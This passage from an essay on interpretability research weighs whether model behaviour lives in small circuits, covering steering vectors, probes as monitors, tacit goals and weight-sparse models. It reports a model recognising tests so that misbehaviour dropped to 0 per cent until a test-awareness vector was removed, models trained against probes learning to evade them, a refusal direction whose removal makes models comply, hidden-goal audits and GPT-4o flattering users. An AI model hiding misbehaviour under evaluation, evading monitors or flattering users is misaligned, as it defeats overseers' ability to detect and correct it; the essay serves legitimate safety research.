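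The LessWrong author tailcalled doubts that the structure needed for prediction is in the network at all. In tailcalled's example, nobody would try to understand a king by studying his molecules, because his role comes from the conflict between farmers and bandits. The molecules may hold some information about that role, but it is spread so thinly that anyone who missed a small fraction of them would lose it. Similarly, training leaves imprints of the world on a network, and tailcalled sees no reason for them to gather in any one place in the weights or activations. On this view, researchers learn more by studying how the training data, or a company's efforts to shape a model's character, affect what the model does.

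One objection is that an imprint can be spread over many neurons and still be simple in another description of the weights, which is what parameter decomposition looks for. Another is that a network has some reason to gather information about kings in one place, because kings matter only in some texts and many later steps can use the same signal that a king is relevant. Sparse autoencoders do find abstract features, but tailcalled argues that these are features of words and text rather than of reality. However, a language model's task is to predict text, so features of text are the ones that matter for predicting its behaviour.

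Looking only at the data also has a more basic problem. Once training ends, the data can affect the model's next output only through the weights, and two models trained on the same data can respond differently to a new prompt. So the weights and the prompt contain everything needed to predict the output. But tailcalled's argument gives reason to doubt that a description in terms of weights or activations would be short. It also draws attention to the loop in which a model writing text reads its own output back at every step. Part of the model's computation takes place in that loop, which circuit research rarely covers.

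### Editing a behaviour without side effects

Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* gives one aim of the field as tracing problems to their causes and making "surgical edits" to fix them. Such edits mainly need some point where the unwanted behaviour is separate from everything else, rather than a small circuit. In Newgas's dense network, every neuron contributes to all 4,950 ANDs, so deleting neurons to remove one AND would damage the rest. But each AND has its own readout weights, so setting those weights to zero would remove it and leave the others unchanged. Conversely, a small circuit is a poor target for editing if many other behaviours depend on its parts.

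Editing a direction in a language model's residual stream can change the model's behavior. The DeepMind team cites its earlier finding that one direction mediates refusal, so removing it makes a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Thousands of heuristics may feed into that direction, but an editor doesn't have to understand any of them.

The team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0 per cent, apparently because the model had become much better at recognising tests. The researchers made a steering vector from the difference in the model's activity between two prompts, one more test-like than the other. When they subtracted this vector while the model ran, the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than this vector from a single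 pair of prompts. Nanda used the case in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) to argue that such work doesn't need complete understanding.

The DeepMind team points out that the steering vector might also carry concepts related to misbehaviour, so the edit could have caused some of the behaviour it seemed to reveal, though the team doesn't think this happened. A complete account of what the vector does would settle the question. Without one, researchers have to look for side effects one test at a time. Many other steering vectors also stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test without changing how often it misbehaved.

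Directions also don't exist for everything people would like to edit. A commenter on *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a 2024 essay by Lewis Smith, reports that steering vectors worked poorly for many of the concepts in a large test. If the relevant information doesn't pass through a few directions, an editor may have to train the whole network further, with little idea of what else the training will change.

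### Detecting hidden reasoning or bad intent

A monitor needs only a readable trace of what it looks for. A probe adds up activity from the whole residual stream, so it doesn't matter how many heads wrote the signal. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called probes a simple and boring technique that works. The DeepMind team had expected probes built from a few sparse features to work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar text, but they mostly didn't.

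Smith gives the best reason to think that some intentions would leave no such trace. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, he accepts that networks represent many things as directions but doubts that they represent everything this way. He worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, including on sparse autoencoders, and gave these as his own views. He argues that some knowledge is tacit, a term he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, so a system can act on it without representing it explicitly. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because a search 200 moves deep gave it a better expected result. It stores the choice but may have no internal variable for the reason. A bacterium also acts as if it wanted to maximise its offspring, although nothing inside it represents that goal.

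A language model's goals matter greatly for safety, but it might pursue a goal as a bacterium does, through many small tendencies that add up. A probe would then have no representation of the goal to detect, and a complete catalogue of features wouldn't list it. Dense computation makes this more plausible, though Smith's argument doesn't depend on density. A tree search, for example, is a short program, yet it doesn't store the reason for its choice anywhere.

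Smith argues that the consequences depend on whether researchers want examples or guarantees. Features can reveal that a model represents something worrying, but failing to find a worrying feature doesn't show that the model is safe unless everything it might do has its own feature. Dense or tacit computation is therefore most damaging to the goal of listing all the features and checking each one.

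Small circuits wouldn't help much with detection either. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a forum post that predates the 2023 dialogue, questions how reverse-engineering a circuit such as the one for IOI would help find deception. A monitor needs examples of the behaviour it is meant to detect, and these are scarce. The DeepMind team warns that a lie detector trained on explicit admissions would do well on a benchmark of them but miss real strategic deception.

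Researchers have therefore built cases with a known answer. In one exercise, they trained a hidden goal into a model and asked other researchers to find it. The DeepMind team considers this a good test of understanding but notes that the investigators could access the training data, which contained some obviously suspicious documents, so part of the task was searching text.

Monitors may also stop working if developers train against them. A model trained until a probe no longer raises an alarm may learn to continue the behaviour without setting off the probe. Some commenters on Leo Gao's essay see this as the best argument for the ambitious programme, because someone who knows how a behaviour arises can correct its cause without training against the probe. Others could reply that, if the computation is dense, the cause may be thousands of small tendencies, with no single place to correct.

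Developers currently find safety problems mostly through behavioural testing. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, defends the field but says he has no success story in safety. When GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it through training and instructions. As far as the public knows, circuit analysis played no part. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large-scale adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail.

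Some automated systems describe a model's activity in sentences, which would suit a dense computation because nobody has to trace its parts. But *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post that criticises the DeepMind team's approach, objects that such a system can invent the thoughts it is supposed to report, and that readers can't trace a given sentence back to the part of the activity that led to it.

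### What the absence of a small circuit rules out

Even if every search for a small circuit failed, the model could still be understandable, because many weak contributions can add up to something simple. The pressure of a gas comes from countless collisions with its container, yet a short law relates that pressure to temperature and volume. Hendrycks and Hiscott don't conclude that models are impossible to understand. They recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering, and report that they have used it to make models more honest and harder to attack. Their argument concerns explanations built up from neurons and circuits, and they expect safety to improve without them.

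The gas law works because the molecules are alike for this purpose, so an average describes them almost completely. The neurons that add by waves are similarly alike, and so are the heads that read labels. The heuristic neurons for arithmetic are less uniform, since each responds to its own range or remainder. If the weak contributions in a computation are all different, an average cannot replace a list of them.

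The number of parts matters less than whether they follow a common rule. A researcher who finds hundreds of contributors can test this by describing the group in one sentence, replacing every member with what the sentence predicts, and measuring how much of the model's performance remains. If most of it does, the computation was dense but understandable. If little does, the rule may be wrong or there may be no rule, and one failed attempt can't show which. Potts regards such failures as a reason to look for better kinds of explanation, and points out that biologists keep studying systems they didn't build and can't measure exactly.

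### What a small circuit leaves open

Finding a small circuit doesn't show that we understand the model, because the circuit may be one of many that pass the same tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the intermediate steps to match the model's own activity at each layer. The pronoun shortcuts that Drori found through pruning are behaviourally faithful on the prompts used to find them, but not explanatorily faithful.

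Even a circuit with the right parts may be hard to explain. In the 2023 dialogue, one participant discussed a neuron that fires on French text, which might be "a French neuron" or might do something nobody understands that happens to be useful only in French. Large models contain several such neurons, and they presumably don't all do the same job. If we predicted the neuron's activity from the label "French" and subtracted the prediction from the real activity, the difference might contain most of what the neuron contributes. Smith makes a related point about a feature for Arabic. Finding the feature shows where the model stores the information, but not whether the model recognises the script, the grammar or something else.

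Labels can also mislead when researchers base them on too few examples. Hendrycks and Hiscott recount a 2021 study of the language model BERT in which the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron seemed to share a clear pattern. In a different collection of text, other kinds of sentences activated it most strongly.

Leo Gao acknowledges part of this problem. In his team's weight-sparse models, randomly chosen neurons and connections are much less interpretable than those in the published circuits. He also says that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the field's strongest tests. Researchers fall back on weaker tests that some circuits can pass. He wants them to value rigour enough to publish circuits that look no more impressive than earlier ones but pass harder tests.

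### Building sparsity in

Leo Gao responds to density by training models in which it can't easily arise. He points out that every head in the IOI circuit has 64 channels, while his team's circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons in all. His team built new models instead of interpreting existing ones, which makes the comparison harder, but he expects the methods could be extended to existing models.

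The uses of sparse models depend on their cost. If the extra computing power that his team reported were also needed at larger scale, a sparse model as capable as one that cost $100 million to train would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. The DeepMind team sees no sign that inherently interpretable models will become cheap enough for the most advanced systems. Unless that changes, sparse models will be useful mainly for research, and their value will depend on whether dense models perform the same tasks in the same way.

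Leo Gao doesn't claim that his method will scale. He hopes to build a fully interpretable model on the level of GPT-1, a small language model from 2018, then use the patterns found in it to build an interpretable GPT-2. He also suggests applying sparsity to a small slice of an existing model, for instance by tying a sparse model to it on one narrow kind of text. Another option is to make only part of a network sparse and steer the learning of a chosen behaviour into that part. This would take less compute and would suit cases where developers know in advance which behaviour worries them, but it wouldn't protect against behaviours they hadn't thought to steer there.

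The two camps would judge an interpretable GPT-1 differently. Leo Gao would measure progress by increasingly strict tests of whether the explanation matches the network. The DeepMind team wants practical results on tasks, because it found no way to say what a smaller but nonzero error is worth. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this standard favours whatever beats simple baselines, whether or not anyone understands more as a result. But the team's essay already allows tasks that test understanding directly, such as finding a hidden goal. Researchers could train a hidden goal into both the interpretable GPT-1 and a dense model of similar ability. Investigators of the first model would get its circuits, while investigators of the second would get only prompts, probes and steering. The result would show whether sparse training gives people understanding they can use.
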